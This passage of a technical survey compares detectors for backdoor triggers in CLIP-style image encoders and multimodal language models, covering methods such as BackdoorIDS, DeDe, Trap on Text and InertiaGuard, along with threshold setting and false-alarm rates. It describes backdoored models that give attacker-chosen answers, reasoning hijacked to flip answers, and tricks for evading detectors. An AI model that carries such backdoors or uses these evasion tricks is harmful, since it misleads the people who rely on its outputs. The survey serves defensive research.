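The two photos' embeddings move about the same distance overall, 0.45 and 0.53, so total movement would hardly distinguish them. They differ in how large the biggest jump is compared with the early changes. With any scale factor from 4 to 120, the method would classify both photos correctly.

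BackdoorIDS gives a verdict but no suspicion score, so Huang and colleagues could not report an AUROC for it in *DetectViT*. A user who wants a score could use the smallest scale factor at which all the embeddings form one cluster. That factor is about 3 for the clean photo and 122 for the triggered one. The encoder runs once per masked copy, so trying more factors only requires repeating the clustering.

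### Images the method may misjudge

The embedding jumps only if the mask reaches the trigger. The usual trigger is a 16 × 16 pixel patch in the corner of a 224 × 224 image. Each tile measures 14 × 14 pixels, so the corner tile covers 77% of the patch. If the backdoor fails only when that tile is masked, the detector should miss about a quarter of triggered images, because the masking sequence leaves a quarter of the tiles visible. Huang, Li and colleagues used larger triggers, which cover many tiles, so their results don't establish how well the method works on such a small patch.

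Masking up to 90% of the image instead of 75% would reduce the expected share of missed images from a quarter to a tenth. But Huang, Li and colleagues found that results changed little when they stopped between 50% and 90%. At 50%, the true positive rate was slightly lower for one attack on CLIP, which they attribute to masks that didn't cover the trigger. When they masked the whole image, the false positive rate rose sharply.

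Some clean photos may also produce a jump. In a product photo with a small object on a plain background, the first few masked tiles are probably background. If masking them barely changes the embedding, the radius will be small, and the embedding may then jump when the mask reaches the most recognisable part of the object. Anyone who handles many such photos should measure the false positive rate on them before using the detector.

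Noise points may cause further false alarms. The published algorithm counts the distinct labels that DBSCAN assigns. In the scikit-learn library, DBSCAN labels every noise point −1, so one isolated embedding among 192 would be enough to flag an image. Counting noise can be useful, because a trigger may stop working so late that fewer than five embeddings follow the jump, too few for a second cluster. Running the detector on clean images with and without counting noise would show how many false alarms it causes.

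### DeDe: reconstructing the image

A triggered photo of a cat may have the embedding of an airplane, so a picture rebuilt from that embedding should look different from the photo. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024), presented at CVPR in 2025, builds a detector on this idea.

The defender first trains a decoder, a network that turns embeddings back into images, on a set of auxiliary images. An embedding leaves out too much detail for the decoder to work from it alone. The decoder therefore also receives a few visible pieces of the image, which help with colours and textures. In training, a random mask usually hides 90% of each image, and the decoder learns to minimise the squared difference between the original $x$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

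$$\ell(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

At test time, the mask hides 99% of the image, so the decoder has to rely mostly on the embedding, and the visible pieces are unlikely to include much of the trigger. The detector flags the image if the error $\ell(x)$ is more than 1.5 times the average error in training.

The reconstructions don't always show a different object. Hou and colleagues report that reconstructions of triggered images on a backdoored CLIP model lost a grid-shaped part of the picture, while the remaining pixels looked similar. The reconstruction error was still large enough to expose the trigger.

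Training the decoder doesn't require gradients through the suspect encoder, so it works with a service that returns only embeddings. In one case, training on 50,000 small images took 71 minutes on one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. After that, each test needs one call to the encoder, compared with about 192 for BackdoorIDS.

DeDe caught every triggered image without a false alarm when tested against a patch attack, based on Carlini and Terzis's work, on CLIP. This held whether the decoder was trained on images from ImageNet or from STL-10, a set of object photographs. The result comes from a single backdoored model with a ViT-B/16 encoder.

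Against CTRL, an attack with an almost invisible trigger, the AUROC was 0.912. For this attack, Hou and colleagues masked 75% of each image in training instead of 90%, and added embeddings of random noise images to fill regions that embeddings of clean images don't cover. A user who doesn't know which attack to expect would not know when to make these changes.

### Results on plain patch triggers

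Huang, Li and colleagues compared BackdoorIDS with DeDe and PatchProcessing on two attacks, BadEncoder and Drupe. Both attacks target image encoders trained without captions, which learn to give similar embeddings to differently altered copies of the same image. Drupe also keeps the embeddings of triggered images close to those of clean images, so that they don't form a separate group.

The trigger was a white 10 × 10 pixel square in the lower right corner of a 32 × 32 image, where it covered 25 of the 256 tiles, or about a tenth of the image. The attacker planted the backdoor while training the encoder on CIFAR-10. For the BadEncoder attack, a ResNet-18 encoder then classified house numbers from the SVHN dataset. For the Drupe attack, a ResNet-34 encoder classified GTSRB traffic signs. In each test, 5% of the images (1,302 house numbers and 632 traffic signs) contained the trigger.

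| Detector | BadEncoder: true positive rate | BadEncoder: false positive rate | Drupe: true positive rate | Drupe: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorIDS | 95.78% | 17.38% | 82.75% | 19.18% |
| DeDe | 89.01% | 18.50% | 69.94% | 20.94% |
| PatchProcessing | 84.32% | 22.73% | 74.66% | 25.13% |

BackdoorIDS caught the most triggered images and had the fewest false alarms in both tests, but it still flagged more than one in six clean images. Many of the Drupe images it missed did not activate the backdoor.

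The encoders were much smaller than CLIP and had no paired text encoder. The trigger also covered far more of the image than the patches in most CLIP experiments. These results support the basic idea, but a CLIP user can't use them to predict error rates.

### Why DeDe's results depend on the auxiliary images

DeDe did much better in Hou and colleagues' own experiments. With a decoder trained on STL-10, it caught 97.2% of BadEncoder's triggered images with 2.83% false positives, and 92.1% of Drupe's with 7.9%. Huang, Li and colleagues also trained the decoder on STL-10, but in their tests DeDe caught 89.01% of BadEncoder's triggered images with 18.50% false positives, and 69.94% of Drupe's with 20.94%.

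The test images are one likely reason. A decoder trained on animals and vehicles may reconstruct a clean house number badly, and the large error will make the detector wrongly flag the image as triggered. Hou and colleagues describe STL-10 as out-of-distribution data, meaning that it differs from the encoder's training data. However, nine of its ten classes also appear in CIFAR-10, which they apparently used for testing in these cases. Huang, Li and colleagues tested the decoder on house numbers and traffic signs, which are much less like STL-10.

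The auxiliary images may not explain the whole difference. Hou and colleagues also used DeDe to filter images of house numbers and traffic signs before training and testing a classifier. BadEncoder's attack success rate on house numbers fell from 99.77% to 1.53%, and Drupe's on traffic signs fell from 99.46% to 0.91%. DeDe must have caught nearly all the triggered images, though these figures don't show how many clean ones it flagged.

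The choice of threshold probably matters as well. When half the test images were triggered, Hou and colleagues' true and false positive rates added up to about 100% for nearly every attack, meaning the detector missed about the same share of triggered images as it wrongly flagged of clean ones. A threshold fixed at 1.5 times the training error would be unlikely to produce this balance so often, so they may have set the threshold using the test images' labels, which a user would not have.

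The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.993 for BadEncoder and 0.976 for Drupe in the same tests with the STL-10 decoder. DeDe can evidently separate triggered images from clean ones when the decoder suits the incoming images. A user with a large, representative collection of unlabelled images has good reason to try it. Hou and colleagues allow up to 1% of these auxiliary images to be poisoned.

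### Changing the settings and adding noise

A user of BackdoorIDS can reduce false alarms by raising the scale factor, which enlarges the radius. Huang, Li and colleagues found that as the factor increases, the false positive rate falls sharply at first, while the true positive rate falls only slightly. They therefore recommend a large factor when the user knows nothing about the attack.

Averaging over more than the first five embeddings has a similar effect, because later embeddings are usually further apart, which increases the radius. Huang, Li and colleagues report that averaging over enough embeddings brings the false positive rate close to zero while keeping the true positive rate well above those of the other detectors. The default of five that they used for the comparison is therefore probably not the best setting. But averaging over too many would include embeddings from after the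 jump, and the radius may then become large enough to span the jump.

Larger tiles also reduce false positives, but they detect fewer triggered images. With an 8 × 8 grid, the false positive rate on BadEncoder's test images fell from 17.38% to 12.74%, and the true positive rate fell from 95.78% to 91.26%. On a CLIP vision transformer, the false positive rate fell from 25.76% to 6.67%, and the true positive rate fell by about nine percentage points. The coarser grid needs only about 48 encodings per image.

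A user needs only clean images to measure how each setting affects false alarms, but measuring how many triggered images the detector misses requires a backdoored test model with a known trigger.

The random order of masking had little effect on the overall detection rates. Over ten runs on BadEncoder, the true positive rate stayed between 94.70% and 96.24%, and the false positive rate between 17.32% and 17.82%. These rates don't show whether the detector flags the same clean images each time. If it flags different ones, repeating the test in several random orders and taking a majority vote could remove some of the false alarms.

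Huang, Li and colleagues also added random noise to the incoming images. On BadEncoder's test set, the false positive rate rose slowly as the noise increased. They attribute this to the encoder's poorer performance, since its accuracy on clean images fell quickly. On the CLIP vision transformer, noise had almost no effect. They suggest that its larger images, 224 × 224 pixels, contain enough redundant information to compensate.

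### Backdoors outside the image encoder

BackdoorIDS and DeDe both depend on the backdoor changing the image's embedding. In *DetectViT*, Huang and colleagues tested them on TrojViT, an attack that puts the backdoor in the classification head, the part of an image classifier that turns an embedding into a class. BackdoorIDS flagged only 5% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 10.84% of clean ones. DeDe caught 50.2% of triggered images, with 25.8% false positives. Both would probably also miss the attacks on tuned prompts that Jindal and colleagues studied, because those attacks barely change the embedding.

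Huang and colleagues also tested both detectors on BadViT, which puts the backdoor in the encoder of a vision transformer and uses a patch optimised to attract the model's attention. BackdoorIDS caught 80.79% of triggered images with 9.73% false positives, while DeDe caught 63.97% with 23.29% false positives. PatchProcessing caught the most, 90.61%, but with 18.42% false positives. PatchProcessing's poorer performance in the earlier comparison may therefore be partly due to the ResNet encoders.

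DetectViT, the detector that Huang and colleagues propose instead, uses the transformer's attention weights, which determine how much each tile contributes to the result. A transformer has several attention heads, each of which computes its own set of weights, and on clean images different heads usually focus on different regions. With a patch trigger, nearly all the heads focus on the same spot, while with a blended trigger, some focus narrowly and others broadly. DetectViT flags an image if either pattern is unusually strong. It caught every triggered image from BadViT with a false positive rate of 1.58%, and 90.8% of those from TrojViT with a false positive rate of 5.94%. However, the user needs access to the attention weights, which an embedding service doesn't return.

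## Checking images when the encoder feeds a language model

LLaVA and similar models answer questions about images in free text. An image encoder, often CLIP's, turns the picture into one embedding for each tile. A small network called an adapter converts these embeddings into image tokens, which the language model processes along with the question. Because the answers don't come from a list of classes, a detector can't count label changes, and BDetCLIP lacks the class texts it needs. The user of an online service may see only the answer.

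An attacker can also plant the backdoor in the adapter or the language model by adding poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data. Researchers tested all the free-text detectors below on backdoors planted by fine-tuning, not on a poisoned CLIP encoder.

### Trap on Text: scrambling the question

If a trigger forces a fixed answer, changing the question shouldn't change it. Rong, Huang and colleagues, in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, presented at AAAI in 2026, base a detector called Trap on Text on this:

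1. Ask the original question. Record the answer and the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens (words or parts of words) at each step.
2. Keep the image, replace every token of the question with a random one, and ask again.
3. Check whether the two answers share a phrase of at least a set length. If they don't, accept the image.
4. Otherwise, compute the average entropy of the token probabilities for each answer. Flag the image if the two averages differ by less than a threshold.

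With a clean image, a nonsensical question should make the model less confident, which raises the entropy. This invented example uses a minimum phrase length of three words and an entropy threshold of 0.5.

| | Clean photo | Photo with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to "How many cats are there?" | "There are two cats." | "I can't answer this question." |
| Answer to the scrambled question | "A sofa near the window." | "Sorry, I can't answer this question." |
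| Shared phrase | no | yes |
| Average entropies | 0.2 and 1.6 | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Verdict | accepted | flagged |

The detector needs two queries per image, which roughly doubles the computation. Rong and colleagues say it needs neither the model's parameters nor clean reference data. But step 4 requires token probabilities, which some services don't return, and the user still has to choose the phrase length and the entropy threshold. A user who can see only the model's answers could use step 3 alone, though Rong and colleagues found that dropping either check made the results worse.

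They say combining the checks catches a broader range of backdoors. But the detector flags only images that meet both conditions, so with fixed thresholds the second check can't catch anything the first one misses. It can only remove false alarms, which may let a user loosen both thresholds.

Rong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B on ScienceQA (school science questions) and IconQA (questions about diagrams). They poisoned 10% of the training examples by adding a patch or a blended trigger to the image and changing the answer to "I can't answer this question." Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 91% and 100% of the time. Trap on Text reduced the success rate to 0.3% or less in all eight combinations of model, dataset and trigger. With three methods that use generative models to clean the image (DiffPure, ZIP and SampDetox), it was always at least 69%. When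 only 1% of the ScienceQA examples were poisoned, 4.8% of patch attacks and 1.7% of blended attacks still succeeded against Trap on Text.

Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.01 percentage points, which suggests few false alarms. However, Rong and colleagues don't report a false positive rate, and false alarms on images the model would have misjudged anyway don't lower accuracy.

A fixed refusal of several words is also easy to detect. Rong and colleagues made detection harder by training the model on differently worded refusals, and about 4% of attacks then succeeded. An attacker could go further by making the answer depend on the question, for example by training the model to give a plausible wrong answer to each one. The two answers might then share no phrase.

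A backdoored encoder could cause the same problem. Suppose the encoder gives a triggered dog photo the embeddings of a banana photo, and the language model is clean. The language model will answer "yellow" when asked about colour and "one" when asked about number. Its answers depend on the question just as they would for a real banana photo, so Trap on Text should miss the trigger. BackdoorIDS, which has also been tested on LLaVA, suits this case better because it uses the encoder's embeddings directly.

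### Clean images that get the same answer every time

Some clean images justify the same answer to many questions. A model may say a photo is too dark to make out, whatever the user asks. It may also confidently refuse to discuss a violent picture, and a legitimate refusal looks much like the attack Rong and colleagues tested.

The risk of a false alarm also depends on the question. If the user asks for a description of the image, the model may describe it in response to the scrambled question too, and the two descriptions will probably share a phrase. Only the entropy check then prevents a false alarm. Most questions in ScienceQA and IconQA are about specific facts, so good results on them don't show that the method works for captioning.

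For description requests, a user could replace the scrambled question with a real one that needs a different answer, such as "How many people are there?" A clean model should give a number, while a fixed-answer backdoor should still produce the attacker's text. This wouldn't help with the dark photo. Before relying on the detector, a user should run it on clean images that tend to produce refusals or repeated answers.

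### CleanSight: measuring attention

Rong and colleagues also found that a backdoored LLaVA gives more attention to the image when the trigger is present. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CleanSight, which uses this shift to detect triggered images. For each attention head in three middle layers, CleanSight divides the attention on image tokens by the attention on question tokens. It then measures how far these ratios are from their averages on about 200 clean examples, scaled by their normal variation. It flags an image if the total deviation exceeds the 99th percentile for clean examples.

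Zhang and colleagues tested six attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B, including patch, blended and invisible triggers. The AUROC was close to 1 when they used the middle layers. CleanSight can also block image tokens that receive unusually high attention, so the model answers without them. This reduced the attack success rate from at least 92% to under 5% on two question-answering and two captioning datasets.

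By contrast, blurring the image left the attack's success rate above 98% on both question-answering datasets. Detectors that rely on changing the image to disable the trigger may therefore work less well on these models than on CLIP.

CleanSight requires access to the model's attention weights, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the encoder is clean. They argue that users can detect tampering with a public encoder by comparing its weights with the official release. This is easy, but it doesn't help if the official release already has a backdoor, as the OpenCLIP model with the birthday-cake trigger apparently did. There is also no obvious reason for attention to shift from the question to the image if the backdoor is in the encoder and the language model is clean.

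*Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents EVO-Detect, which combines attention with a comparison of the model's outputs when the image or the question is missing. It uses the fine-tuned model to find poisoned examples in its fine-tuning data, so that the defender can remove them and fine-tune again on the rest. Checking each example takes about four seconds. EVO-Detect isn't a test-time detector, but one of its results may help in designing one. With visual triggers, the F1 score was 25% when the method used only the first token of the answer and 97% when it used the first five.

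### InertiaGuard: models that reason before answering

Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. An attacker can train such a model to reason correctly about a triggered image and then switch to a wrong answer after a phrase such as "Wait, let me think". Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four such attacks in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, and CleanSight's AUROC was never above 0.70.

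Their own detector, InertiaGuard, looks for a change of mind that involves too little uncertainty. At the end of each sentence, it prompts the model to answer immediately and records the probability of each option. For any stretch of reasoning from sentence $i$ to sentence $j$, it computes

$$\text{BI}(i,j) = H_{ij} - D_{\text{KL}}(p_j \,\|\, p_i)$$

Here $H_{ij}$ is the total entropy of the model's token predictions over the stretch, and the second term measures how much the answer probabilities changed from $p_i$ to $p_j$. Suppose there are two options, and their probabilities go from 98% and 2% to 2% and 98%. The second term is then about 3.7. If an honest correction has a total entropy of 6, its score is 2.3. If a backdoored model makes the same switch with a total entropy of 0.5, the score is −3.2. (The probabilities and entropies are invented.)

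The reasoning is that the probabilities a model currently gives to each answer should already account for the ways it might continue. If it gives one answer a 98% probability, a continuation that overturns that answer should be unlikely, so the model should show high uncertainty while generating it. A backdoored model has been trained to change its answer this way, so it generates the continuation with little uncertainty.

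The detector considers only stretches of text with at least one token whose prediction changes strongly when a black frame replaces the image. It compares the lowest score among these stretches with a threshold set on 50 clean examples of the model's reasoning. This requires access to token probabilities for altered inputs, not just the model's answers.

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InertiaGuard's average AUROC was 0.993 on two datasets of the kind used to train the backdoors and 0.979 on two others. These figures exclude triggered images on which the attack failed. Zhang, Wei and colleagues also tried to evade the detector. Their most effective method spread the change in the model's answer over several small steps, which lowered the AUROC to 0.856 on one dataset. The main tests used multiple-choice questions. With open-ended questions, the detector caught fewer attacks at a low false positive rate.

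### Asking a second model

A defender can also use a separate model to check whether the suspect model's output fits the image. Xu, Yang and colleagues do this with a detector called PRISM in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026). They argue that an independent model doesn't share the backdoor, so the trigger shouldn't make it agree with the attacker's answer. Their suspect models are ordinary image classifiers, so PRISM still needs a class list.

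The second model, CLIP by default, scores every class. The score $S_i$ averages the image's similarity to the text prompt for class $i$ and its similarity to the average embedding of images already accepted in that class. If the suspect model predicts class $\hat y$, PRISM computes

$$\Delta = \exp\Big(S_{\hat y} - \max_{i \neq \hat y} S_i\Big)$$

A value below 1 means that the second model prefers another class. PRISM doesn't reject every such image. For each predicted class, it tracks the mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and skewness $\gamma$ (lopsidedness) of the accepted values, and sets the threshold at

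$$\tau = \mu - \Big(2 - \frac{\gamma}{2}\Big)\sigma$$

If $\Delta$ is at or below $\tau$, PRISM uses the second model's class instead.

Suppose that for "airplane" the mean is 1.4, the standard deviation 0.3 and the skewness 0, so the threshold is 0.8. CLIP scores a real airplane at 0.8 for "airplane" and 0.9 for "bird". This gives a $\Delta$ of 0.90, and PRISM accepts the suspect model's "airplane" although CLIP would have been wrong. A triggered frog photo that the suspect model calls "airplane" scores 0.2 for "airplane" and 1.1 for "frog", so $\Delta$ is 0.41 and PRISM rejects the prediction. (These numbers are invented.)

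Xu and colleagues tested PRISM against 11 attacks. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the average attack success rate from 96.4% to 0.8%, with a true positive rate of 99.5% and a false positive rate of 5.8%. The true positive rate covers only triggered images that fool the suspect model, and the false positive rate covers only clean images that the model classifies correctly. With CLIP as the second model, PRISM takes 12.5 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia A100.

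The second model has to be trustworthy too. In a test on microscope images of tissue, Xu and colleagues planted the same backdoor in the suspect classifier and in QuiltNet, a specialised vision-language model, then used QuiltNet as the judge. The attack still succeeded 98.4% of the time. Having ordinary CLIP check QuiltNet first reduced the success rate to 4.5%, but that again requires one model known to be clean. An attacker can also mislead a clean judge. Writing "Plane" on the images raised the attack success rate against PRISM on CIFAR-10 to 15.6%. Xu and colleagues excluded triggers that add visual features of the target class from this test, arguing that such triggers change what the image really shows.

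Xu and colleagues argue that a clean second model can check the suspect model even if it is too inaccurate to replace it, because it only has to detect predictions with unusually little support. On the GTSRB traffic signs, CLIP was right only 25.1% of the time, compared with about 98% for the suspect models. PRISM still caught 96.3% of successful attacks, with 6.8% false positives. Accuracy fell to 93.4%, which is far better than using CLIP alone.

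This answer is convincing for specialised tasks but not for general ones. On STL-10, CLIP alone was right 97.1% of the time and the suspect model 64.8%, so the user would do better to use CLIP. A weak judge can also lower accuracy, which fell from 98.7% to 87.9% when CLIP checked the tissue classifier directly.

The closest evidence for free text comes from Zhang, Wei and colleagues, who compared InertiaGuard with judges that read the suspect model's reasoning. The table gives the average true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate.

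| Detector | Datasets like the backdoor's training data | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that sees only the text | 56% | 10% |
| Judge that also sees the image | 91% | 35% |
| InertiaGuard | 97% | 90% |

A judge that sees the image does much better, but it still missed about two-thirds of the attacks on the other datasets, which cover mathematics and university subjects. One likely reason is that models make more mistakes on hard questions even without an attack. A judge that flags those mistakes needs a stricter threshold to keep false alarms at 5%, so it misses more attacks. PRISM's success with a weak judge may therefore not carry over to free text, where a wrong answer can be much more plausible than labeling a frog as an airplane.

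## Setting the threshold and handling flagged images

Most of the detectors described so far need a threshold. The usual way to set one is to score a set of clean images and choose a cut-off from their scores.

### The lowest clean score as the threshold

Niu and colleagues set BDetCLIP's threshold at the lowest score in a small set of clean images. BDetCLIP treats low scores as suspicious, so it flags any incoming image that scores below the threshold. If a detector treats high scores as suspicious, the equivalent threshold is the highest clean score.

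A short argument gives the expected false positive rate. Suppose the reference set has $n$ images and a new clean image comes from the same source. Ignoring ties, one of these $n+1$ images has the lowest score, and each is equally likely to be that one. The probability that it is the new image is

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

This is 1% with 99 reference images and 0.1% with 999, whatever the detector and however its scores are distributed.

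*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) stresses that a guarantee of this kind holds only on average over possible reference sets. A user has just one set, and an unlucky set gives too many false alarms for as long as it is in use. The false positive rate exceeds some value $a$ only if none of the $n$ reference images comes from the lowest-scoring fraction $a$ of all clean images, which has probability $(1-a)^n$. With 99 images, the true rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%, the user needs 299 images. For 0.1%, the user needs 2,995.

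The rule also makes the threshold depend on a single image. If one triggered image gets into the reference set, the threshold can't be higher than its score, and the detector will on average miss at least half of all triggered images. Setting the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score is safer and gives an average false positive rate of $k/(n+1)$. With 999 images and $k = 10$, the average rate is 1%, and one triggered image has little effect. The actual rate still varies between reference sets, and Bates and colleagues note that it could quite possibly exceed 1.5% with 1,600 images and a target of 1%.

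Niu and colleagues call their rule relatively simple and say that a user could instead set the threshold based on the share of attacks missed. That would require examples of triggered images, which most users don't have.

BackdoorIDS outputs only a verdict, but a user who converts it into a score, as described earlier, could use clean images to set a threshold in the same way.

### When incoming images differ from the reference set

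The calculation fails if the incoming clean images come from a different source. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold gives a false positive rate of 0.1%. If new clean images score one standard deviation lower on average, the rate rises 18-fold to 1.8%. If they score higher, there are fewer false alarms, but triggered copies of these images may also score higher and go undetected.

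*Backdoor as Probe* (2026), which presents a defence of CLIP against adversarial examples, sets a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on clean ImageNet images and keeps it for every other dataset. This fixes the false positive rate at about 5% for images like those in ImageNet, but the rate could be quite different for medical scans or cartoons.

An image's quality can affect detection as much as its subject. When Huang and colleagues compressed the test images for BackdoorIDS with JPEG, detection on a backdoored CLIP vision transformer was stable at first but broke down once the quality setting fell below 40 out of 100. They attribute this to the loss of fine detail. A service that compresses uploads should therefore compress its reference images the same way.

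An overall false positive rate can also hide large differences between classes. A rate of 1% could mean that the detector flags half the images in a class that makes up 2% of the traffic. A separate threshold for each class would solve this, but at 299 clean images per class, 1,000 classes would need 299,000 images.

After deployment, the user can monitor the share of images that the detector flags. If they expect 1% and get 3%, either an attack is under way or the incoming images have changed, and looking at a sample may show which.

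### A guarantee on false alarms

Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, presented at NeurIPS in 2023, prove a guarantee for a single reference set. The user chooses a maximum false positive rate $\alpha$ and a probability $\delta$ of exceeding it. For a detector that treats high scores as suspicious, the threshold $\lambda$ satisfies

$$\hat F(\lambda) = 1 - \alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

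Here $\hat F(\lambda)$ is the share of reference images that score at or below $\lambda$. The square root is a safety margin, because the reference scores only approximate the scores of all clean images. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the false positive rate is at most $\alpha$. The proof assumes that reference images and incoming clean images are independent draws from the same distribution, so this guarantee does not cover the changes described above.

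With 1,000 reference images and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.043, so the user can't guarantee a rate below 4.3%. To guarantee 5%, the user must set the threshold so that only about 7 of the 1,000 reference images lie beyond it. An exact calculation for one threshold would allow nearly 40. The formula is stricter because it relies on an inequality that covers every possible threshold at once. Guaranteeing 1% this way would take more than 18,000 images, compared with 299 for the lowest-score rule.

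If the chosen limit is too low for the formula, Xian and colleagues use the most extreme clean score as the threshold, as Niu and colleagues do. Xian and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, but the earlier argument does. With 1,000 clean images, the user can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 0.3%.

The limit on false alarms doesn't guarantee that the detector catches any triggered images, since a detector that never flags an image would also satisfy it. Xian and colleagues point out that proving a detection rate requires assumptions about the triggered images, and the defender doesn't know what those look like.

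Their own score measures how far an image's embedding lies from the average of 1,000 clean embeddings, relative to the normal variation in each direction. Against ten attacks on ordinary ResNet-18 classifiers, its AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.71 to 0.99 on GTSRB. The measured false positive rates matched the theoretical limits. They did not test the score on CLIP.

This score uses the same clean images to learn the normal variation and to set the threshold. New clean images may then look more unusual than the reference images, especially because the set has only 1,000 images and each embedding from the ResNet-50 version of CLIP has 1,024 numbers. Xian and colleagues reduce this problem by smoothing the estimated variation. Bates and colleagues avoid it by splitting the clean data, using one part to fit the detector and the other to set the threshold.

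### Why AUROC is not enough

A user who has chosen a false positive rate still needs to know how many triggered images the detector will catch. AUROC doesn't measure this, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

We can estimate the true positive rate if we assume that clean and triggered scores both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Take BDetCLIP's average AUROC of 0.964 with "ant" as the target:

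1. Measure scores in standard deviations. Clean scores then have mean 0, and triggered scores have mean $-d$.
2. A random clean score minus a random triggered score has mean $d$ and variance 2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. Since $\Phi(1.80)$ is about 0.964, $d = 1.80 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.54$.
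4. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is at −2.33. The share of triggered scores below it is $\Phi(2.54 - 2.33)$, or about 59%.
5. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is at −3.09, and the share is $\Phi(2.54 - 3.09)$, or about 29%.

The table repeats the calculation for other AUROCs in the range that BDetCLIP achieved on ordinary triggers.

| AUROC | True positive rate at 5% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
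|---|---|---|---|
| 0.896 | 55% | 29% | 10% |
| 0.930 | 67% | 41% | 16% |
| 0.964 | 82% | 59% | 29% |
| 0.990 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

Real scores may not be normally distributed, and the share of triggered images caught can then be very different. In the earlier case where all triggered images have the same score, a detector with an AUROC of 0.964 would catch none of them at a false positive rate of 1%. If 96.4% of triggered images scored below every clean image and the rest scored above them all, the AUROC would also be 0.964, but the detector would catch 96.4% of triggered images with no false alarms. To find out which case is closer, a user needs the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, measured on a backdoored test model.

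### False alarms when attacks are rare

BackdoorIDS caught 95.78% of triggered images in the BadEncoder test and wrongly flagged 17.38% of clean ones. At the same rates, a service that received a million images, 100 of them triggered, would catch about 96 of the triggered images and wrongly flag about 174,000 clean ones. Only about one in 1,800 flagged images would be triggered.

Test sets contain far more triggered images. Huang and colleagues put the trigger on 5% of their test images, and Niu and colleagues on 30%. The table applies the same two rates to a million images in each case.

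| Share of images triggered | Triggered images caught | False alarms | Share of flagged images that are triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 287,340 | 121,660 | 70% |
| 5% | 47,890 | 165,110 | 22% |
| 0.01% | 96 | 173,783 | 0.06% |

At these rates, a flag multiplies the odds that an image is triggered by 95.78/17.38, or about 5.5. A flag is therefore useful evidence if the odds are already substantial, but of little use if they start at 1 to 9,999. For half of the flagged images to be triggered at those starting odds, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 clean images.

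A stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more triggered images. Under the normal assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.964 and a false positive rate of 0.1% would catch 29 of the 100 triggered images and raise 1,000 false alarms.

Bates and colleagues describe a way to limit the share of false alarms among flagged images directly. The user collects a batch of $m$ images and computes for each one

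$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference images that score at or below } x}{n+1}$$

They sort these values from lowest to highest, find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $kq/m$, and flag the $k$ images with the lowest values. Here $q$ is the largest share of false alarms they will accept among the flagged images. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the values depend on one another because they all use the same reference set. Bates and colleagues prove that the average share of false alarms still stays at or below $q$.

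This method requires a very large reference set to detect rare attacks. Suppose 100 of a million images are triggered and $q = 10\%$. To flag all 100, along with about 11 clean images, the flagged images must have values of at most about 0.000011. The smallest possible value is $1/(n+1)$, so the user needs about 90,000 clean reference images. With only 1,000, the method would flag nothing unless about 10,000 images scored below the whole reference set.

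Counting flags by predicted class might work better, because a backdoor usually sends all triggered images to the same class. If the 174,000 false alarms were spread evenly over 1,000 classes, each class would have about 174. The target class would have about 96 more, far beyond the random variation of about 13. In practice, false alarms are uneven, so the user would compare each class's count with its usual level. This could expose a repeated attack without identifying each triggered image, but it wouldn't catch an attacker who sends only one or two triggered images.

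### Rejecting flagged images

The simplest response is to refuse flagged images. Huang and colleagues measured the effect by counting every flagged image as a classification failure, whether or not it contained a trigger. The table gives their results for BadEncoder. ZIP and SampDetox, the purification methods from the previous section, use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, to clean every image before classification.

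| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.48% | 79.11% |
| BackdoorIDS | 4.53% | 65.69% |
| DeDe | 10.90% | 63.96% |
| PatchProcessing | 15.11% | 59.26% |
| SampDetox | 11.38% | 63.52% |
| ZIP | 15.89% | 62.15% |

BackdoorIDS stops nearly all the attacks, but clean accuracy falls by 13.4 percentage points. The loss comes entirely from refused images, as the model is still right about 79.5% of the time on the clean images that BackdoorIDS accepts. Whether this is acceptable depends on the consequences of a refusal. For example, someone uploading a profile picture can choose another one, but a hospital can't discard one scan in six.

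The attack success rate of 4.53% is slightly too high to fit the reported true positive rate, since the detector missed only 4.22% of triggered images. The two figures may come from runs with different masking orders.

An attacker can also try again after a refusal. If the detector misses each triggered image independently with probability 4.22%, an attacker who sends 20 of them has a 58% chance of getting at least one through. Limiting the number of attempts per account would make the detector more useful.

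### Checking the Drupe results

BackdoorIDS caught 82.75% of triggered images in the Drupe test, and the images it missed were less harmful than those it caught. The attack succeeded on 48.98% of the 109 missed images, compared with 89.51% of the 523 caught. The detector therefore caught about 90% of the triggered images that fooled the model.

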